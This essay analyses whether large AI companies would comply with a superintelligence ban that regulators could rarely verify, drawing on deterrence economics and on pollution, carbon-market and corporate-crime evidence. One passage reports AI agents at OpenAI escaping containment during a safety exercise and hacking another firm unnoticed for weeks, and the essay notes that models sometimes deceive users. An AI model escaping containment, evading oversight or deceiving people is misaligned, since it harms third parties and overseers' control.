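# Would large AI companies obey a superintelligence ban that regulators could not check?

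## The proposed bans and why compliance would be hard to check

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody has shown that they have built it, but several AI companies name it as their goal, and since 2025 campaigners and a few members of the US Congress have tried to prohibit it. The usual objection is that a regulator can find a data centre but can't easily tell what the researchers who use it are working on, so a company could announce that it had stopped and carry on in private. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable AI models. The question is whether they would obey a ban if the government could rarely catch them breaking it.

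### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and strong public support. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon.

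The one-sentence statement leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus and how anyone would measure public support, and it does not address how a government would find out that a company had broken the rule. Its signatories agree on little else, so settling these questions would probably have kept some of them from signing.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the idea into a bill. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their ban would be permanent, whereas the Statement's signatories wanted one that could be lifted with scientific and public agreement.

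The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, they note that Meta and OpenAI had each promised to stop developing systems they could not operate safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In the sponsors' view, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

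The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and the release of its full text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, gave two tests. A system would count if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the full text made the first test harder to meet, because a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The second test now covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

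The change from matching humans to beating them matters because, under the first wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the banned technology was already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI on a level with human reasoning. The later wording puts the line above human level, though lawyers could still argue at length over what "most domains" means.

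Casar also names a category of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes this category as part of the ban, giving as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the regulator to watch for. The difference is large because existing models already lie to their users some of the time, so a flat ban on any system able to deceive people would cover products that millions of people use now.

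Stan reports that, alongside the permanent ban, a temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (the individual multiplications and additions that computers perform while a model learns). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence. According to Roll Call, firms would also have to submit plans before they develop a system and win final approval before they release it to the public.

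A person who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors' first summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary does not define the phrase, which ordinarily means that the state dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because attempts count, a prosecutor would not have to wait until someone had finished building a superintelligence.

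The sponsors' September 3 documents give little detail about how the department would find violations. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Monitoring at every stage implies some right to look inside a company, but the sponsors mention no inspection power in these documents, and no protection or reward for whistleblowers who report violations to the authorities or the public. Summaries this short often omit such clauses, so their absence is only weak evidence of what the sponsors intend.

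The bill is unlikely to become law soon. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Joey Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced it, President Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. No hearing or vote had been reported by early December, and the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

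The ban has some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, endorsed it, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Others who share the worry want a measure that governments can check. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban, and had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the United States and China.

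### What an outsider can see

A ban on superintelligence is really a ban on several activities, and some of them are much easier to see than others.

Sales are the easiest activity to police, because anyone, including a regulator or a rival, can buy access to a commercial model and test it. A company that put a superintelligence on the market would therefore reveal that it had broken the ban. Construction is also easy to police. Sanders had introduced a different bill in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. An inspector could check compliance with that bill from the road.

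In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out in detail how governments might police a halt. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, so they have strong reason to look for ways to make it work. They argue that governments could check computing power because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and few companies make them. Governments would first locate existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and surprise inspections. They would then track each new chip as it leaves the factory. Finally, they would monitor what the chips do, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

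With that machinery in place, Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Their limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar pause. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025, but the pause would not cover them.

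A limit of this kind is also easier to check in a country with no AI industry than inside a large AI company. An Nvidia B200, a common data-centre chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at half its rated speed, so a thousand of them would reach 10^25 operations in about two months. Buying that many chips would be a big and conspicuous purchase for a start-up, but a company that already owned 100,000 for legal reasons could use 1 per cent of them. An outside observer would see the same building and little change in the electricity bill.

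The purpose of a training run is even harder to determine. A company can use the same chips and much of the same code to train a customer-service model or a system meant to design its own successor. The number of operations tells an inspector how large the run is, but very little about what the company hopes to get from it. The permanent ban applies to models based on their capabilities, so somebody would have to test the model itself to enforce it, and the developer can decide when a model is ready for testing.

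Research on algorithms leaves the least evidence of all. A better training method may begin as an idea and a few small experiments, on machines that the company also uses for permitted work. This research matters a great deal because better algorithms and data make a model of any given scale more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at exactly their limit will grow more capable over time, possibly much more, and that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. So a company could fully obey a limit on training operations and still get closer to superintelligence every year. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would prohibit the research itself and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and similar means. A government could add search warrants and reviews of training code. But most of these methods work only if an insider talks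 or an investigator already has a reason to look.

Requiring approval before public release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model internally. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides points out in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest labs increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, and that the public does not always see the most advanced ones. Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, want the government to monitor how good these systems are getting at AI research, which suggests that it can't do so now.

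Even the developer may not know what its models are doing. During a safety exercise at OpenAI, over a thousand AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, according to Axios. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the office of Sanders, a politician who wants to regulate the company. If that figure is even roughly right, an outside inspector without access to the logs would have had little chance of detecting the breach.

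For these reasons, the permanent ban, at least as it applies to development, is a hard-to-verify ban, meaning a legal prohibition whose breach a regulator could seldom observe from outside the firm. The pause is only partly hard to verify, because an outsider has a fair chance of noticing a breach by a newcomer but a poor chance of noticing one by an established developer.

### When breaking a rule pays

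Economists have a standard way of thinking about rules like this, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated a would-be offender as someone considering a gamble. Breaking the rule brings a gain, G. With some probability, p, the violation comes to light, and the offender then loses an amount L. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, breaking the rule pays when

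G > p × L

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. p is the probability of detection by any route, whether a leak to a journalist or a government inspection. L is everything the offender loses if caught: the fine, lost customers, the charter, and any part of the gain it has to hand back.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a forbidden project would be worth $10 billion to a company and discovery would cost it $40 billion. If the regulator, working alone, has a 5 per cent chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $2 billion, and the company comes out $8 billion ahead on average by cheating. To deter cheating at that detection rate, Congress would have to raise the loss above $200 billion. The alternative is to raise the chance of discovery above 25 per cent, the break-even point. At 30 per cent the expected penalty is $12 billion, and the company does better to stop.

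Becker saw that the chance of capture and the severity of punishment are partly substitutes. Catching offenders costs more than imposing harsher sentences, so a state that can't afford much detection can punish the few it catches very severely. Prison terms of 20 years and shutting down the company fit that approach, whether or not the sponsors intended it. But the substitution is exact only for people who are indifferent to risk. In Becker's fuller version, people who enjoy a gamble respond more to a higher chance of capture than to a harsher punishment, while cautious people respond more to the harsher punishment. Founders of AI companies may not be cautious, so harsh penalties may deter them less than better detection would.

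The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker with one set of gains and losses. In reality, an engineer who faces prison weighs different consequences from a shareholder who faces a fall in the share price, and neither can act without other people's cooperation. This simple version also doesn't account for people who obey the ban because it is the law.

The regulator's own 5 per cent is therefore only a starting point, and six other groups could also put pressure on the company. Employees would know about a forbidden project and could report it. Directors and executives could be personally liable for it, which would give them a reason to stop it. Investors could refuse to fund it or sell their shares. The other three are potential gatekeepers, private parties that can block a violation by withholding something the firm needs. An auditor could refuse to sign the accounts, an insurer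 could refuse to cover the company or its leaders, and a cloud provider could refuse to rent out the computing power.

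## The view that large companies would mostly obey

Supporters of a ban doubt that large companies make Becker's calculation for every law. They expect most companies to stop because the work would be a crime, even if regulators were unlikely to catch any that continued.

On AI risk forums, supporters of this view have focused mainly on researchers. They argue that most researchers want to do work that they can publish and that society sees as good or at least harmless. A ban would make both harder, even if a determined group could get around it. If the FBI also believed it had a mandate to investigate, that might deter more people, even if agents could only charge them with a loosely related offence.

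The wish to publish probably matters less at a frontier developer than at a university, because frontier developers already keep many of their training methods secret and researchers still join them. Researchers are less willing to give up respectable work for a salary than to give up publishing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bolder claim in *Why a research ban*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a law against publishing clever new AI algorithms "would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all ...". The figure is a guess, based on the idea that most people avoid crimes serious enough to bring intelligence agencies after them. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network. They expect the police and intelligence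 agencies to deal with those people as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage.

This is weaker support for voluntary obedience than it sounds. Anyone can see a published paper, so a law against publishing is fairly easy to enforce, and a company could obey it by keeping its discoveries secret. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume vigorous enforcement. The harder case is a company that secretly breaks the ban when the regulator rarely detects violations.

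### The Harrington paradox

The best evidence on that case comes from pollution control. Factories seem to obey environmental rules far more often than Becker's formula implies, given that inspectors rarely come and fines are small. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington. To explain it, Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, kept Becker's assumption that firms are purely selfish but changed how the regulator behaves.

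Harrington's regulator sorts firms by their record and seldom inspects the ones it trusts. When it catches a trusted firm breaking the rule, it moves that firm to a watched group, which faces more frequent inspections and larger fines. A watched firm can return to the trusted group by passing an inspection. Getting caught therefore harms a firm much more than the first fine alone, because the regulator then watches it more closely.

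Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the idea in a laboratory for *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

| | Trusted group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying, per period | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of an inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Effect of an inspection | A violator moves to the watched group | An obedient firm has a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group |

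A firm that looked only at the current period would never obey, because 200 is more than either expected fine. But suppose the firm looks ahead, and gives costs in the next period 90 per cent of the weight of costs today. In the watched group, obeying costs it 50 more than the expected fine. In exchange it gets a 45 per cent chance of returning to the trusted group, since an inspector comes half the time and then releases it nine times out of ten. If the firm plays as well as it can, its expected bill for all periods to come is about 877 when it starts in the watched group and about 600 when it starts in the trusted group. Going back is therefore worth about 277. Allowing for the odds and the delay of one period, the chance of going back is worth

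0.45 × 0.9 × 277 ≈ 112

The firm pays an extra 50 for something worth 112, so it obeys, even though the expected fine alone would not have persuaded it.

The same firm cheats when it is in the trusted group, because a violation there costs it an expected fine of 10, plus about 50 for the risk of being moved to the watched group, while obeying would cost 200. Over the long run it spends about 31 per cent of its time in the watched group, and it obeys only then. That is a lot of obedience for a regulator who collects an average of about 7 per period in fines, but it is well short of "mostly obey".

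Harrington's explanation is hard to apply to a superintelligence ban. A new ban has no past violators, so every AI company would begin in the trusted group, where firms with substantial compliance costs cheat. A regulator can tolerate a factory that pollutes until an inspector arrives, but the sponsors of this ban want to prevent superintelligence from being built even once.

People follow Harrington's logic only loosely. Cason and Gangadharan gave these choices to 114 students. A perfectly calculating player would never obey in the trusted group and always obey in the watched group, but the students obeyed 11 per cent of the time in the trusted group and 63 per cent in the watched one. Cason and Gangadharan also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a 1998 study by Helland which found that regulators inspected American paper mills more often for three to six months after discovering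 a violation.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows what obeying costs them. An AI regulator would have only a rough idea of what a company was giving up. Harrington also assumed that an inspection always reveals whether a firm is obeying, which would seldom be true of AI research. The threat of being put in a watched group would mean little if the penalty for a first offence were the end of the company, so Congress would also need a milder penalty, such as several years of intrusive audits, for Harrington's incentive to work.

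### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System limits carbon dioxide emissions from more than 12,000 power stations, factories and other sites in 31 countries. Each site must report its emissions every year, have an outside auditor approve the report, and hand over one allowance for every tonne emitted. A site that hands over too few owes a fine for each missing tonne, which was originally €40 and rose to €100 in 2008. The rules are common to all the countries, but some national regulators enforce them much more actively than others, so the market is a good place to study how much enforcement affects compliance.

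Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2023), in *Policing carbon markets*, found high compliance almost everywhere. In the later journal version, the official compliance rate is 98.8 per cent of plants since 2006. Non-compliance is 1 to 3 per cent on most measures and about 4 per cent on a strict reading of the law. Regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines, but Calel and colleagues could confirm only €2.1 billion. Some of the gap may reflect court cases and bankruptcies. Differences in the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it explained only 12 per cent of the variation in compliance.

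Supporters of the optimistic view can fairly point out that most plants obeyed even where regulators reported punishing nobody. But they can't assume that conscience or reputation explains the other 88 per cent of the variation, some of which may be noise. Calel and colleagues looked for a reputation effect and didn't find one. Some regulators publicly named offenders, which should have worried companies listed on a stock exchange more than private ones, but listed companies complied no better in response. However, investors could already look up the same information, so the test may have missed a real effect.

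Obeying also cost the plants little. Governments gave most of them free allowances, especially in the early years, and up to 2020 the plants emitted only about 95 per cent of what the available allowances permitted. Calel and colleagues warn that compliance may not last as the limits tighten. An AI company under a superintelligence ban would have to give up a project that it may regard as its whole purpose.

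The biggest difference from the ban is that carbon market regulators could see most violations. A public registry recorded each plant's approved emissions and the allowances it had handed over, so anyone could find a shortfall. Regulators often knew who had broken the rule and did little about it. The carbon market is therefore good evidence that firms obey when punishment is unlikely, but much weaker evidence that they obey when nobody can see violations.

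Calel and colleagues also looked for signs of hidden violations, in which plants report false emissions. They used Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30 per cent start with a 1 and higher first digits are progressively less common. People who invent figures tend to break this pattern. When the fine rose in 2008, the reports of small plants drifted slightly further from Benford's law, while those of large plants moved closer to it. Calel and colleagues take this as a suggestive sign that some small plants switched from open violations to secret ones, though the method can't identify which plants did so.

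Nobody can tell from that result whether the large plants were more honest because of their size or because they had to measure their emissions more precisely, which makes lying harder. A frontier developer would be large like those plants, but it would be measured even more loosely than the small ones.

Even a compliance rate of 98.8 per cent might not be enough for a ban on superintelligence, because every company has to obey it. A carbon market can tolerate a few cheats because total emissions still fall. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could build superintelligence and that each had a 98.8 per cent chance of obeying in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five obeyed would be about 94 per cent over one year and about 55 per cent over ten.

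### Reputation, duty and other people's fines

If fines explain so little, something else must make many firms obey. Sociologists who interview managers offer a possible explanation: the "social licence", meaning the public expectations a company must meet to operate without opposition, whether or not the law requires it. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) used this idea in *Social License and Environment Protection* to explain why some pulp and paper companies did more than the law demanded. Campaigners, journalists, local politicians and sometimes customers enforce the licence, and they can reduce a company's sales or draw regulators' attention to it.

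Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan also tested whether firms respond to the punishment of others, which criminologists call general deterrence. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), they started from eight serious penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, and telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries. Only 42 per cent recognised the case from their own industry, although 89 per cent could remember at least one fine against another company. 63 per cent said that such news had at some point led them to act, most often by reviewing their existing procedures.

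These managers were not weighing the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the rules, as Becker's model assumes. Of those willing to guess the fine in their industry's case, 68 per cent underestimated it by a factor of about ten. Managers who thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most of the firms already meant to comply, for reasons of reputation or duty, and that a penalty elsewhere prompted them to check that they were complying and reassured them that they were not foolish to spend money on it.

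A hard-to-verify ban may be weakest at reassuring companies that their rivals are obeying it. Thornton and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War: about 20 per cent of people will obey any regulation, 5 per cent will try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent will go along as long as the authorities catch the 5 per cent. An AI company that stopped work would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. If the regulator caught nobody, the company would have no good way to tell whether everybody was obeying or the regulator couldn't detect violations.

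A sense of duty doesn't depend so much on other people's behaviour. Thornton and colleagues mention Flannery and May's study of metal-finishing firms, in which cost stopped affecting managers' intentions once the possible harm to human health was large. That is encouraging for a ban whose supporters think everyone's life is at stake, though managers may find it easier to state such an intention than to act on it at great expense. A sense of duty also requires managers to agree that the forbidden activity is harmful. Few people who run a metal-finishing plant believe dumping cadmium in a river is good for the world, whereas some people who build AI believe superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty.

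Fines matter even to firms that mostly comply. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide rate of water pollution violations by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. The reduction shrank to about 27 per cent in the second year, and formal warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

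That seems inconsistent with managers barely remembering other firms' penalties. One possible explanation is that Shimshack and Ward studied a small industry. There were about nine large mills to each regulator, so a manager could easily hear what had happened at another mill. The frontier AI industry is also small, so a single prosecution might have a big effect on the other companies. But the mexils' regulators could easily find violators to fine, because mills had to report their own emissions every month and an employee who falsified a report could go to prison. Under a hard-to-verify ban, the regulator would have to find a violator before it could deter other companies by prosecuting one.

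Wider research on corporate crime does not support the view that a ban alone would stop large companies. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies. Neither laws alone nor punishments alone had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory programmes, such as regular inspections combined with education, had some effect, but it varied with the type of study. Only combinations of several measures deterred offending consistently. The studies covered very different offences, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such reviews, gives this one a "low" confidence rating.

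### Is there really a paradox?

Some economists think the Harrington paradox is largely an illusion. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, examined records from Norway, where inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations seemed fairly rare. The puzzle mostly disappeared when Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones. Firms committed plenty of minor violations, which regulators treated leniently, but fewer serious ones, for which the authorities could credibly threaten harsh punishment.

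Selfish firms would behave this way. Nyborg and Telle add that researchers elsewhere have not documented the paradox well either, and that it should count as a hypothesis. Calel and colleagues later studied the European carbon market, which is better documented than any case available to Nyborg and Telle. But compliance in that market was cheap and violations were visible, so it doesn't fully answer them.

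A ban on superintelligence would clearly belong with the serious rules. Twenty years in prison is a harsh punishment, and harsh punishment seems to have worked in Norway. But the threat there was credible, which requires that the authorities have a reasonable chance of learning about violations. If Nyborg and Telle are right, those who expect large companies to mostly obey can't count on goodwill to make up for poor detection.

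A literature review on the website of the EPA, the American environmental regulator, also finds that monitoring and enforcement remain critical to how firms behave. It adds that they may reduce pollution significantly even in industries where most firms already comply.

### Do large firms obey more than small ones?

There are sensible reasons for thinking that large companies would be more likely to obey. A large company has a brand to protect and a legal department to explain the rules, and it may find it hard to keep a secret among thousands of employees. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries. They found that deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones, and that most chemical firms that were sensitive about their reputation chose to go well beyond what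 the law required. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs* reports similar evidence from interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, where social pressure was generally weak and ordinary regulation remained essential.

Factories may not do what their managers tell interviewers. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply*, used official records of air pollution at 116 American pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. The mills complied about three quarters of the time, and they estimated that doubling a mill's size cut its compliance rate by about 6 per cent. Managers of larger mills weren't necessarily less honest, since a big mill has more equipment that can go wrong.

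The size of the parent company made no significant difference to whether a mill complied, but mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections and more to other measures, such as penalties and notices of violation. Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution in the same industry and found that smaller mills were more likely to break the rules. Because these two careful studies of one industry had conflicting results, size is weak evidence of whether a company will comply.

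A breach of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is another relevant case. The treaty required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists at NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that emissions had unexpectedly risen. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Later measurements showed that more than half of the increase came from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11*, evidence also emerged that 18 Chinese companies were using the gas to make foam.

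The evidence doesn't settle whether the culprits were all small workshops or included large chemical companies. Air samples can trace a gas to a province but not to a company, and a count of foam makers doesn't establish their size or who sold them the gas. The optimistic view would gain support if the large companies had obeyed the ban, but finding out whether size made the difference would also require knowing how many large firms had the same opportunity to break it and turned it down.

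Foam makers had been using substitutes called HCFCs, whose supply was first restricted in 2013. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* suggests that some firms may have gone back to CFC-11 because they did not want to move to the next generation of substitutes. If so, they obeyed the ban while they had a convenient alternative and broke it when obeying became harder.

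China then carried out nationwide inspections and promised heavier penalties. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, around 10,000 tonnes below the yearly average for 2014 to 2017, according to *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer* in Science News. The campaign group EIA (2021), whose investigators had tested foam samples from Chinese factories, gives most of the credit to the clampdown. It has an interest in saying so, but Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, also think timely reporting and action by government and industry probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

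### When a violation leaves nothing to measure

Scientists on another continent were able to detect the CFC-11 emissions because the gas drifted into the open air. Even so, emissions from eastern China had been high for about four years before anyone reported the problem. The treaty's members responded by expanding their network of measuring stations, according to the University of Bristol, but such stations could not detect a better training algorithm.

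The findings on measured pollution apply best to the visible parts of a superintelligence ban, such as sales. A regulator could punish a company that sold a forbidden model, and its rivals would probably take notice, as the paper mills did. The high compliance rate in the carbon market and the drop in violations after a fine are much weaker evidence about research inside an established developer, because in both cases the regulator already had the pollution figures.

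Habit and duty would carry over better to a ban that regulators could not check, because they influence people inside the firm, who know what it is doing. Thornton and colleagues describe managers who hear of a new rule, assume that breaking it would be both wrong and dangerous, and comply without estimating the odds of being punished. Lawyers and compliance staff at a large AI company might well react the same way, and a project that needed their approval would then be hard to continue. But Thornton and colleagues interviewed people who had lived with more than 25 years of serious environmental enforcement. They caution that their results have little bearing on the early years of a regulatory programme, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would be in those early years.

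The need for a social licence, meaning public acceptance of its business, would give a large AI company some reason to obey the ban. Public anger can hurt an AI company as badly as it can hurt a chemical company, but the public first has to learn about a banned project. Until someone reveals it, the only pressure comes from the company's fear of exposure.

In Gray and Shadbegian's study, mills that broke water pollution or workplace safety rules were also more likely to break air pollution rules. If AI companies behave similarly, their record on promises and laws that outsiders can check is some evidence of how they would treat a ban that outsiders could not check.

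## The view that the prize is too large for penalties to deter

A paper mill that breaks its permit saves some money on equipment. A company that built superintelligence might own the most valuable technology in history, and people who expect companies to break the ban think a prize of that size would outweigh habit, duty and reputation. Their argument has three premises:

1. Superintelligence would be worth more to a company than any penalty could take away.
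2. The company that built it might become too powerful to punish.
3. Each company fears that its rivals will cheat first, in which case obeying means losing.

The first premise would be reason enough for a company that cares only about money to carry on. The third could push even a company that would prefer to stop into doing the same.

### The deterrence trap

Coffee (1981), a law professor, argued in *No Soul to Damn* that when a company stands to gain a lot from a crime, the fine needed to deter it can be more than the company has. He called this problem the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 per cent chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to cancel out the gain, and the company couldn't pay it. A court also couldn't send the company to prison, as it could a person who was unable to pay.

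In Becker's terms, if p is the probability of punishment and V is everything the company is worth, the expected penalty can never exceed p × V. This limit applies even to the "corporate death penalty", because dissolving a company costs its owners only V.

For a frontier developer, V is enormous. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If a forbidden project had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery destroyed all of the company's value, the expected penalty would be about $175 billion. That would deter almost any ordinary corporate crime, but it would not deter a company that expected to gain $500 billion from superintelligence.

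| Gain from the forbidden project | Detection probability needed if the company keeps the gain | Detection probability needed if it loses the gain too |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 3% | 3% |
| $175 billion | 10% | 9% |
| $500 billion | 29% | 22% |
| $1 trillion | 57% | 36% |
| $2 trillion | No probability is high enough | 53% |

The middle column follows Coffee's example, in which the company keeps its gain whatever happens later. The last column assumes that the authorities step in before the company has profited, so it loses both the gain and V. The two columns differ little for small gains and a lot for the biggest ones. Even certain ruin wouldn't deter a company from a $2 trillion prize it could keep, but a slightly more than even chance of losing everything, including the prize, would.

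These figures probably overstate the penalty a regulator could threaten, because the ban itself would leave the company with less to lose. Investors would pay $1.75 trillion for an Anthropic that is free to keep building more capable AI. If half of that value came from systems the ban would prohibit, an Anthropic that obeyed would be worth $875 billion, and the largest expected penalty at a 10 per cent chance of detection would be about $88 billion.

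Prosecutors also seldom take everything a company has. Coffee points out that severe penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders, and that judges may refuse to impose them for that reason. Coffee's later book *Corporate Crime and Punishment* describes how American prosecutors since the 2008 financial crisis have let companies avoid convictions through deferred prosecution agreements, in which the government holds off prosecuting as long as the company meets certain conditions. The prosecutors hoped leniency would encourage cooperation, and they lacked the money and staff for long cases. If a company caught breaking the ban had only a one in four chance of being dissolved, and otherwise received a token fine, the $175 billion would shrink to about $44 billion.

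The trap applies only to penalties on the company. A twenty-year prison sentence is as long for the head of a trillion-dollar company as for the head of a small one. Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue both the firm and the people who made the decision. Braithwaite and Geis were more hopeful still. In *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*, written in the Reagan years, they argued that deterrence and public disgrace could succeed against corporate crime, although both had lost favour as ways of controlling ordinary crime.

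### How often large companies get away with it

The trap matters only when the chance of detection is low, as it seems to be for most corporate crime. The best-studied case is price-fixing. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a cartel in any given year. They could study only cartels that were eventually caught, so the chance for all cartels may well be lower.

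Price-fixing has been lucrative for cartels. *Price-Fixing Overcharges* (Connor, 2014) collected hundreds of estimates of how much cartels had raised their prices and found a median of about 23 per cent. *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (Boyer and Kotchoni, 2015) corrected similar data for errors and bias and found about 16 per cent.

The chance of detection grows with time, though, so any estimate of it needs to state the period it covers. A cartel with a 15 per cent chance of getting caught each year would have a 62 per cent chance of getting caught within six years. Similarly, a 10 per cent annual chance of discovery would give a three-year AI project a 27 per cent chance of discovery, which raises the maximum expected penalty for a company of Anthropic's size from $175 billion to about $474 billion.

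Coffee thought cartels were easier to expose than most corporate crimes. Dozens of companies may take part, each with employees who know about it, and when high prices attract a new competitor, the members have to recruit it or drive it out. A crime inside one firm has neither weakness. Coffee added that managers who break safety rules can often tell themselves they are making a judgement call. An engineer deciding whether a model is about to beat humans in "most domains" could easily do the same.

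Foreign bribery is a closer match, because the firm and the official it pays both want to keep it secret. *Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) estimates from American enforcement cases that a firm that paid bribes had only about a 6 per cent chance of facing charges, and that bribery was profitable on average even after penalties. To remove the incentive, the authorities would have had to raise the chance of catching a briber to nearly 60 per cent or make the penalties about nine times larger. These estimates depend on assumptions about undiscovered bribery, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that penalties were far too small or too rare to deter it.

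Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, examined large companies' own records of internal investigations. The companies had confirmed far more misconduct than regulators punished, on average a case every few days. Much of it was presumably minor compared with a secret superintelligence project. The records are a problem for both sides of this debate, because they show that large firms regularly break rules without the public hearing of it, but also that people inside those firms often find out.

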